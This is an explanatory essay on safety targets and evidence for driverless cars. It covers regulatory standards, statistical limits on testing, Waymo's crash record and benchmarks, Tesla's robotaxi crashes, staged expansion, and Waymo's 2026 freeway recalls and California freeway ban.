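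The department judges careful driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It decided against a numerical target because British fleets will be too small for some time to give statistically significant results. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is authorised. These are good reasons, but the department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them, and a car could pass every behavioural test and still fail in rare situations that nobody tested.

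UN News reports that the draft UN rules also require a car to match or exceed a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and does not favor any method. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact test, in which the reference driver is good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Anyone assessing a claim of "careful and competent" driving should ask which reference driver the company used.

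**Absence of unreasonable risk** has at least two meanings. The European Commission defines it relative to the risk of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. In US recalls, according to Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a regulator has to identify a specific defect. A fleet that drove like average 18-year-olds might crash more than the drivers it replaced but still meet the recall standard, because it would have no single fault to fix.

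Some rules and standards set a limit per hour of operation. For automated driving, the EU's rules give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours, based on accident data for cars, lorries and buses. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The limits for aviation and industrial machinery are older and stricter. For large passenger aircraft, each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows one dangerous failure per 100 million to one billion hours.

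The table compares these figures with human driving, using Koopman and Widen's death rates for the US and UK and an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour.

| Benchmark | What it counts | Hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| US human drivers | Deaths | 2.5 million |
| UK human drivers | Deaths | 6.4 million |
| EU indicative limit | Deaths | 10 million |
| IEC 61508, strictest level | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 100 million to 1 billion |
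| Large passenger aircraft | Catastrophic failures of one type | 1 billion |

The rows give rates for different things. An aircraft with 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, each at its limit, would have one every ten million hours, and one failure can kill hundreds of people. An hourly limit also becomes stricter per mile as speed rises. At 60 miles an hour the EU figure equals one death per 600 million miles, and at 15 it equals one per 150 million.

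Hourly failure rates work best for parts that break at random, such as valves and sensors, because engineers can test many copies and count the failures. A driving system can mistake a child for a shadow even when no part is broken, and it will make the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. An hourly target for such a system therefore means little unless its operating limits are also stated.

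### Whether to deploy early

Each of these standards can delay a launch, and people can die because of the delay. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research organisation RAND, argued that waiting for perfect cars leaves far-from-perfect human drivers at the wheel. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates the effect of waiting by comparing road deaths across 500 possible futures. In the model, early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in the near term in most.

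One pair of scenarios compares launching automated cars in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, with waiting until 2040, when they are almost perfect. The cars launched in 2020 improve sooner because they drive more miles and encounter more situations, and they are about 90% safer than the average human driver by 2035. The early launch saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 for the late launch.

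The difference is 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, or an average of 26,000 per year of delay. The first cars would save very few of those lives. If cars that are 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 185 of the 37,000 annual deaths on US roads. Nearly all the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are much safer and most people use them. RAND's argument therefore depends on whether an early launch brings that later period forward. A year of extra testing that delayed every later improvement could lead to tens of thousands more deaths. If engineers kept learning at the same pace from test fleets and simulation, that number would be far smaller.

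The model also assumes that the first cars are 10% safer. Nobody would know this at launch, and Kalra herself asked how anyone could tell when cars had reached a given level of safety. A team that is unsure faces a choice like the two-period example, except that people also die on the roads while it waits, and those deaths are just as irreversible. So irreversibility doesn't automatically favour delay. The team has to compare the deaths it risks by launching an unsound car with those it could prevent by launching a sound one.

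Koopman and Widen object that a lower death toll can hide harm to particular people. They cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians bear a new risk for the benefit of people inside cars. A launch justified by future improvement also exposes current road users to danger for the benefit of future ones. A defender of RAND's position can reply that delay also harms people, who are easier to overlook because nobody can name them. That reply is persuasive when the cars are already safer for every group, but much less so when pedestrians are worse off.

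The cars also bring a new risk of common-cause failures. Koopman and Widen argue that a power cut, an overloaded mobile network or a bad software update could make safety forecasts inaccurate if they treat crashes as random and independent. A fleet could beat the human benchmark for years and then lose much of its advantage within a week.

RAND's researchers most readily concede the objection about public trust. Kalra said that a major backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study suggesting that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Survey answers may not predict what people will accept once the cars are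 familiar, but they suggest that a 10% improvement leaves little protection against a backlash.

More recent results have made the choice between cars 10% safer than human drivers and nearly perfect ones less stark. The UK consultation cites Waymo's own research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. That is close to the 90% improvement that RAND called nearly perfect, but it comes from one company, and that distance is too short to compare deaths.

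The two sides also agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Koopman agrees that once self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers on average, they should not be held back just to wait for a better average. But he also wants them to meet other conditions, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unjustified breaking of traffic laws, and an ability to avoid crashes that matches a competent professional driver's. A large margin on one condition cannot make up for failing another. A fleet that halved total deaths but hit more children outside schools than human drivers do would still fail until its operator fixed the fault or kept the cars off those streets.

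## Gathering enough evidence

Once a team has chosen a target failure rate, it has to work out how much testing would show that the system meets it. For rare failures, this is usually more testing than anyone can do before launch, so teams add other kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose serious events happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). A long clean run would be very unlikely if the rate were high, so the run is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't reject is the solution of

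e^(−λn) = 0.05

which is λ = 2.996/n. This is the rule of three: after n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. A million clean miles rule out rates above three per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but a million miles can't show that.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million.

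A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by going 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would take even more driving, 8.8 billion miles. Over that distance, at the human rate, there would be about 96 deaths.

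The rule also holds only if the test miles resemble the ones the car will drive in service, so a clean record in Phoenix is not evidence of safety in snow. The rate has to stay constant, so strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count. The events also have to be independent. A fault that strikes the whole fleet once in five years will probably not appear in a one-year test, however many cars take part.

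### Why testing cannot reach the strictest limits

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is far too strict to verify by testing. By the rule of three, verifying it would require three billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft 342 years of continuous flying. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

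They also considered having several teams write separate versions of the software and letting the versions vote, so that each version would need only a modest failure rate that engineers could test. This redundancy may well make the system safer, but as with any backup, the combined failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently. To prove that they do, engineers would have to observe how often the versions fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

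Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after n clean hours the chance of another m clean hours is

n / (n + m)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 99% sure that a system will run for m hours without failing, the tester first needs to see it run for 99m hours without failing.

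A tester who already has good reasons for confidence, such as a careful development process or a long record with similar systems, needs less evidence from testing. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but pointed out that at very low failure rates, nearly all of the final confidence would come from those prior reasons. Nobody can measure such reasons precisely enough to support a figure like one in a billion.

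Neither argument implies that such systems are unsafe. Airliners have become extremely reliable, and the best evidence of that came from decades of flying. Driving is also easier to assess, because the safety standard set by human drivers is much lower. Showing that a system meets the EU's indicative limit of one death per ten million hours would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles an hour. A fleet that drives four million miles a week could cover that in a little over four years. But it would be carrying passengers during those years, so the evidence would arrive long after the decision to launch.

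### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Simulation lets engineers test a system in millions of dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

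The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if speeding or drinking caused a crash, replacing the driver with software that does neither removes the cause. The method also can't cover crashes that no human would cause. An automated car may cause some of these, for instance by braking hard for a shadow. Simulated pedestrians and drivers behave as the programmers expect, so the simulator tends to leave out the same surprises that the driving software wasn't designed to handle.

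Replaying recorded drives avoids some of this, because the situations really happened. But the other people in a recording can't react to the new software. If a cyclist swerved because the original car crept forward, the recorded cyclist will still swerve when the new software waits. The further the new software departs from what the original car did, the less the replay shows about how it would perform on the road. Replays of past failures also become too easy over time, since engineers have usually tuned the software on them.

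Another method is to run the software while a person drives, without letting it control the car, and compare its choices with the driver's. This is safe and gathers a lot of data from ordinary roads, but it doesn't show how the software's errors would build up. If the software would have drifted slightly towards the kerb, the driver keeps the car centred, so the software makes its next choice from a good position. It could agree with the driver 99.9% of the time and still be unable to complete a trip. Someone also has to decide which was right when the two disagree.

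Near-misses, such as hard braking or passing very close to a cyclist, are much more common than crashes, so a team can measure them in far fewer miles. But they predict crashes only if the ratio of near-misses to crashes stays the same. For example, human drivers might have one serious crash for every 1,000 near-misses, while an automated car has half as many near-misses per mile but one serious crash for every 200. Judged by near-misses, the car would look twice as safe, but it would have two and a half times as many serious crashes per mile. A team that rewards engineers for reducing near-misses may change the ratio without noticing.

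### The safety case

The safety case brings this evidence together. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe without a driver in this city", and breaks it into smaller claims about sensors, software, maintenance, remote staff and so on. This continues until each claim is narrow enough for a test or analysis to support. A reader can then see which evidence the main claim depends on.

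UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products published in 2020, describes what such an argument should cover. It lists hazards and questions that the developer must address or give a reason for dismissing, requires an independent assessment, and calls for measurements after launch that would show if a claim was wrong. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. This makes it flexible enough for technology that changes quickly, but two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

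Waymo has published its own method for assessing safety, with the absence of unreasonable risk as the top-level goal. It divides possible hazards into those of the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operations, and sets acceptance criteria for them. Waymo assesses each candidate release against those criteria before it carries passengers. It uses crash statistics to check this process afterwards, and says they are not meant to establish what counts as safe enough. Anyone relying on Waymo's argument should ask for a release's results as well as the criteria, and for examples of releases that failed.

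A company may write a safety case just to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. A good assessor therefore looks for evidence that would prove the safety claim false, and checks whether anyone tried to find it.

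### Waymo's record in counts

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September, Waymo announced that they had been in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been, and 82% fewer with any injury.

The company's safety hub, a web page with downloadable data, also gives the number of crashes avoided, so readers can work out the counts. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three. The intervals below assume the human figure is exact and account only for chance variation in Waymo's count.

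| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance alone can't plausibly explain any of these differences. The most striking percentage is also the least precise, since it comes from three crashes.

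The percentage has also changed with each edition. An earlier version of Waymo's hub, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, gave a 92% reduction in serious crashes. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave 94% over 220 million miles to March. All three percentages imply a count of three crashes, so the reduction grew only because the expected number did. News reports quote whichever edition was current, and some add errors. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts the fleet at about two million miles a week, but also says the total had grown by 50 million miles since the previous report three months earlier, which is nearly four million a week. Taking figures from the hub and noting the end date is safer.

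The roughly 100 million miles without another serious crash may reflect better software or good luck, but may also partly reflect delays in getting police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists cases as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

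The counts also illustrate the problem with near-misses. There is about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark, compared with one for every 61 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones instead of three. That error would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but the same method could make the next system look safer than it is.

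### How the human benchmark works

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo builds its benchmark. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

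Waymo compares how many of its vehicles are in crashes per mile with the same figure for human-driven vehicles. Official summaries usually count crashes instead, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would therefore make an equally safe fleet look almost twice as dangerous.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, have checked the comparison another way. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the incident reports that all US operators of driverless cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and they excluded about a quarter of these, such as those on private property. They read the rest and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22%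 of them to the police, even counting the doubtful cases.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same cities would have had about 203. Waymo's count is 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with nonfatal injuries were 81% less common. In Austin, Waymo did no better than human drivers, but it had only two crashes there, so the result is weak evidence. There were too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo did better or worse. The hub's count was larger, at nine against an expected 65, and shows a clear advantage.

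The 81% is weaker confirmation of Waymo's 82% than it looks, because the two analyses adjust for unreported crashes differently. Waymo raises the human count to allow for unreported injuries, while Teoh and colleagues remove the minor Waymo crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Their injury rates for human drivers are also much lower, as this table of injury crashes per million miles shows.

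| City | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Waymo | Waymo's cars, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is more than five times the IIHS one. Much of that gap probably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where its cars operate, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is more sensible for judging how its cars drive, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen.

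A deliberately harsh test compares every injury crash that Waymo reported in these four cities with the lower human rates, which leave out minor injuries. Waymo still has about 53% fewer crashes on this test. The size of its advantage therefore depends on the choice of benchmark far more than the narrow interval of 79% to 85% suggests.

The check is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied both the mileage and the incident reports. No federal rule requires operators to publish their mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Infobae also quotes him warning that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and his colleagues had to read every report by hand, and they say that won't be possible for much longer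 as fleets grow.

### What critics say about the comparison

Infobae reports that some critics share Koopman and Widen's concern about emergency braking. They say that comparing Waymo's cars with old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows that such braking works. Waymo replies that emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would prevent about an eighth of crashes, far fewer than Waymo's cars avoid. The hub also shows 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where current braking systems help much less.

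Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars more directly in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. So newer vehicles explain little of the gap, although Waymo's involvement in the study is a reason for caution.

The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by distracted and drunk drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car meets Britain's "careful and competent" standard. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulation. It can't make the same comparison with crash records, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

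Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers counted, 31 involved an empty car, and most of those damaged only property. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. This suggests that empty seats aren't the main cause of the reduction. But empty cars still add traffic, and if robotaxis greatly increase the miles driven, total injuries will fall by less than the injury rate.

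Raw totals can mislead in the opposite direction. According to Infobae, federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months. Many were trivial. In 41% of the collisions reported on the hub, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. The reporting rules also changed partway through the count. An amended federal order took effect in June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025), and the IIHS researchers say it raised the damage threshold for reports. A fall in minor crashes after that date may therefore only reflect the change in reporting rules.

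### What the record leaves out

At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had had none, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. The hub doesn't list deaths separately, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The human figures from Teoh and colleagues, which count vehicles in fatal crashes on surface streets in Waymo's cities, suggest that the expected number of such vehicles is closer to six. On that basis, two fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles would be enough to leave the comparison inconclusive.

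The total also combines many versions of the software. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and stayed on the road for a month, or about 16 million miles. It would cause around 11 extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo combines versions because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group. For the same reason, the record offers little assurance about the release on the road today. By the rule of three, showing that a release is no worse than human drivers takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash, and the whole fleet needs more than three weeks to drive that far.

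The benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. None of the five service areas gets much snow. Someone planning a service on freeways or in a snowy city like Chicago can be somewhat reassured by the general quality of the software, but can't assume the 95% figure applies there.

Crash counts also leave out some kinds of harm. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a driverless Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. The news report *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* explains that such incidents rarely appear in the data that companies must give the federal government. Cars that stall without hitting anything, as many did in San Francisco's blackout, also rarely appear in that data. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that combined safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing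 down rare failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

The hub also leaves out crashes in which the Waymo car touched nothing, even if it may have helped to cause them, because police records leave out human drivers in the same situation. This keeps the comparison even, but it could hide a real difference if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do. An operator should keep its own log of blocked emergency vehicles, stalls and no-contact crashes, and set limits for them before launch.

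### What Tesla's smaller record can support

Tesla's robotaxi service has far less evidence behind it. For most of a year, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential. It then released them, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists all 17 crashes, which happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. Two involved minor injuries, one of which needed hospital treatment. In six, the Tesla was standing still when someone else ran into it.

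The crash descriptions are useful to engineers. Cars hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole and a kerb, which suggests trouble with small or unusual obstacles. Two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Readers can't calculate a crash rate from the list because it doesn't include mileage. Every car also had a safety monitor, so even with mileage the record wouldn't show how the software performs alone. The much greater distance that Tesla owners have driven with driver assistance doesn't show this either.

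The rule of three gives a rough idea of how many miles Tesla would need. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. With two injury crashes on its record, Tesla would need about 1.9 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it does better. For serious injuries it would need nearly 18 million miles without one, and for deaths it would still need 275 million. If Tesla published its mileage, outsiders could at least check whether it had met the requirement for injury crashes. To support a claim that the cars are ready to run without monitors, Tesla would need miles driven without monitors.

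## Widening the operating limits in stages

No team can drive far enough before launch to prove that serious failures are rare, so some of the evidence has to come from running the service. Operators limit the danger by starting with a small service and expanding it as evidence accumulates.

### The usual sequence

A driverless car programme usually goes through five stages. At first the software runs in the background while a person drives. It then takes control with a safety driver aboard. Next, the company removes the safety driver and carries only its own employees. After that it admits a limited group of public riders, and finally it offers a wider service. The table lists suggested conditions for each step forward and each step back.

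| Stage | What the operator learns | What must be true before the next stage | What should trigger a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Where the software's choices differ from a driver's | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement | A new kind of serious disagreement appears |
| Safety driver | How errors build up when the software is in control | Simulations of what would have happened without the driver's interventions meet the target failure rate | The driver prevents a crash of a kind the team thought it had ruled out |
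| Driverless, employees only | How the car copes when nobody aboard can take over | Every car that could not continue reached a safe state | A car strands its passengers or blocks traffic and staff cannot clear it quickly |
| Limited public service | How passengers, other drivers and emergency services behave around the cars | Crashes and near-misses are within limits set in advance | The cars do something the safety case said they would not do, even if nobody is hurt |
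| Wider service | Which rare situations and shared faults remain | Each new area or type of road has its own evidence | One fault affects several cars at once |

The team should write these conditions down before a stage begins, for the same reason it sets the failure rate before seeing test results. If a stage ends on a date the company has promised investors, the stage's results can't change what happens next.

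The sequence starts again for each new set of conditions. A car that has passed through all five stages on city streets is back near the beginning when it first drives on a freeway or in snow.

A company with a permit still needs to expand in stages. In November 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), the company had not announced when it would start driving in the new areas. Waymo still had to decide how much of the permitted area its cars were ready for.

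### How a small stage caps the loss

The rule of three offers a simple way to choose the size of the next stage. If a fleet has driven n miles without a serious crash and the next stage covers m miles, then even at the upper bound of 3/n the operator should expect only about

3m/n

serious crashes. An operator that will accept one expected crash at worst can therefore plan a stage of n/3 miles. After three million clean miles, the next stage would be one million.

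Total mileage then grows by a third with each clean stage. It takes about 14 million miles to show that a release causes serious crashes no more often than human drivers do (see the previous section). Starting from one million miles, an operator would need ten stages to reach that distance. An operator that accepted a worst case of three expected crashes per stage could double its mileage each time and would need four.

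Limiting the number of cars running new software matters as well as limiting miles, because a shared fault can affect many cars before anyone reacts. Suppose a release has a fault that causes one injury crash every 10,000 miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and engineers need two days to notice the problem and withdraw the release. There will be about 30 crashes if 1,000 cars are running it, but probably one or none if only 20 are.

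But those 20 cars would take nearly a year to drive a million miles, so they would probably miss a fault that appears once in several million. Small stages reveal common faults while the potential harm is limited, but rare faults may not appear until the larger stages. An operator therefore has to be able to return to narrower limits even after a service has run well for months.

### Waymo's freeway service

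Waymo took a long time to reach freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as saying that freeways had been a goal since Google began the project in 2009. He called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, first to riders who had signed up to try new features. It kept the cars to about 65 miles an hour and said they might use surface streets in heavy rain. The company added freeway rides in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September.

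Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. He said the company had studied such cases deeply and made sure its software could handle them all. The first cases in Waymo's recall filings of its vehicles entering closed freeway lanes came five months later.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What followed |
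|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars handled closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled the cars and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere |

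The first two rows come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs showing that a ramp was closed, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo's field safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incursions, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them, so the recall meant updating the software and filing a public report.

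The update helped the cars recognise freeway construction, gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. It started installing the update on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because public rides resumed later than the first trips.

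*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a second freeway recall, which covers the later incursions. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

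According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo changed its operating limits that day to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. Two days later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

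Waymo filed the second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. At the end of the month it still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

### No collisions, but an imminent hazard

Waymo said the construction-zone events on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV concluded that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its reason, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, was that the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

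The DMV's argument about what could happen next is stronger than Waymo's about what has happened. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 incursions from October onwards. But if each incursion had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of none in 11. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of nearly one in four per incursion. The people most exposed to that risk are workers on foot beside fast-moving cars.

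The incursions were also clustered, with 18 of the 24 in the table happening on just four days. This looks like common-cause failure, with several cars failing at the same confusing closure. It further weakens the clean record, because three cars that pass through the same closure are hardly three independent tests.

The useful rate is how often Waymo's cars enter a closed freeway lane when they encounter one, and nobody can work that out from the number of trips. Eleven incursions in about six weeks is a small number for a service that makes more than half a million trips a week, but most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. Waymo's case would be stronger if it could show that human drivers enter closed lanes just as often.

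### Why the surface-street record did not carry over

When freeway rides began, Waymo said its driverless cars had covered about 100 million miles. Koopman warned at the time that miles at low speeds don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet a second, so the software has less time to interpret an odd row of cones. The car also has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25, so a mistake does more damage.

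The safest response can also change. On a city street, a car that is unsure can usually slow down or stop at little risk. On a freeway, stopping in a lane risks a crash from behind, so the software has to weigh the hazard marked by the cones against the danger from traffic. Waymo's explanation of the May incursions suggests that its software misjudged this balance. City driving would have given the company few chances to discover the mistake.

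The crash record would not have shown it anyway. When a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, it adds crash-free miles to its operator's total and slightly lowers the crash rate.

Some evidence carries over. A camera that detects motorcycles well in the city will probably do so on a freeway, at least at similar distances. A team that wants to reuse old evidence should check each claim in its safety case and mark those that depend on speed, road layout or the ability to stop. Those claims need new evidence before the first public ride.

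### Checking a fix for a rare failure

Waymo restricted freeway driving and then relaxed the restrictions twice in 2026, and both times cars entered closed lanes again, though the closures differed. After the April incidents, Waymo worked on the cars' failure to notice planned closures. In May the cars drove between cones. In the autumn, according to Tiền Phong, they failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Each fix may have worked for the incidents that prompted it and still failed at the next unfamiliar closure.

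Time without an incident is weak evidence that a fix works. Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin in September. The incursions in the second recall filing began in October, more than three months after the cars began returning to freeways.

It is better to count closures. Suppose that before the fix, one in every 200 cars that met a closure drove into it. By the rule of three, the new software would have to get past 600 closures without an incursion to show it was any better, and past 6,000 to show it was ten times better. The closures also need to be different, because 600 cars passing the same cones is little better than one test.

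Cars encounter closures too rarely in ordinary driving, so engineers have to look for them. They can send cars with safety drivers to roadworks that highway agencies have announced, build closures on a test track, and vary recorded ones in simulation. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Whenever a specialist takes over near a closure, engineers should simulate what the car would have done next to learn whether it would have driven in. They should also reserve some closures for testing and not tune the software on them.

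Some faults are much easier to check. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another over a fault in how its cars respond to people directing traffic. In May, one of its cars had stopped correctly for a police officer, then lost sight of the officer behind crossing vehicles. It drove on before the officer allowed it to and hit another vehicle. Engineers can recreate that situation by hiding the officer from different angles and for different lengths of time.

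Waymo finished the update for that fault on 6 November, before filing the recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that most violations by Waymo's cars around school buses happened after an update meant to prevent them, so finishing an update doesn't show that it works.

The relaunch should be a small stage of its own, perhaps with a few dozen cars in one city. Waymo had carried freeway passengers for months before the May pause, but those months provided evidence only about the old software, so they don't justify resuming at close to the old scale.

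### Who should decide on a retreat

The operator usually sees a problem first and can act fastest. Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incursions, long before a regulator could have investigated. It was slower in April, when the first car drove into a closed zone in Phoenix on the 11th but the committee didn't begin its review until the 20th, the day after five more cars had done the same. If the first incursion had automatically kept cars away from planned closures until someone reviewed it, the other five might not have occurred.

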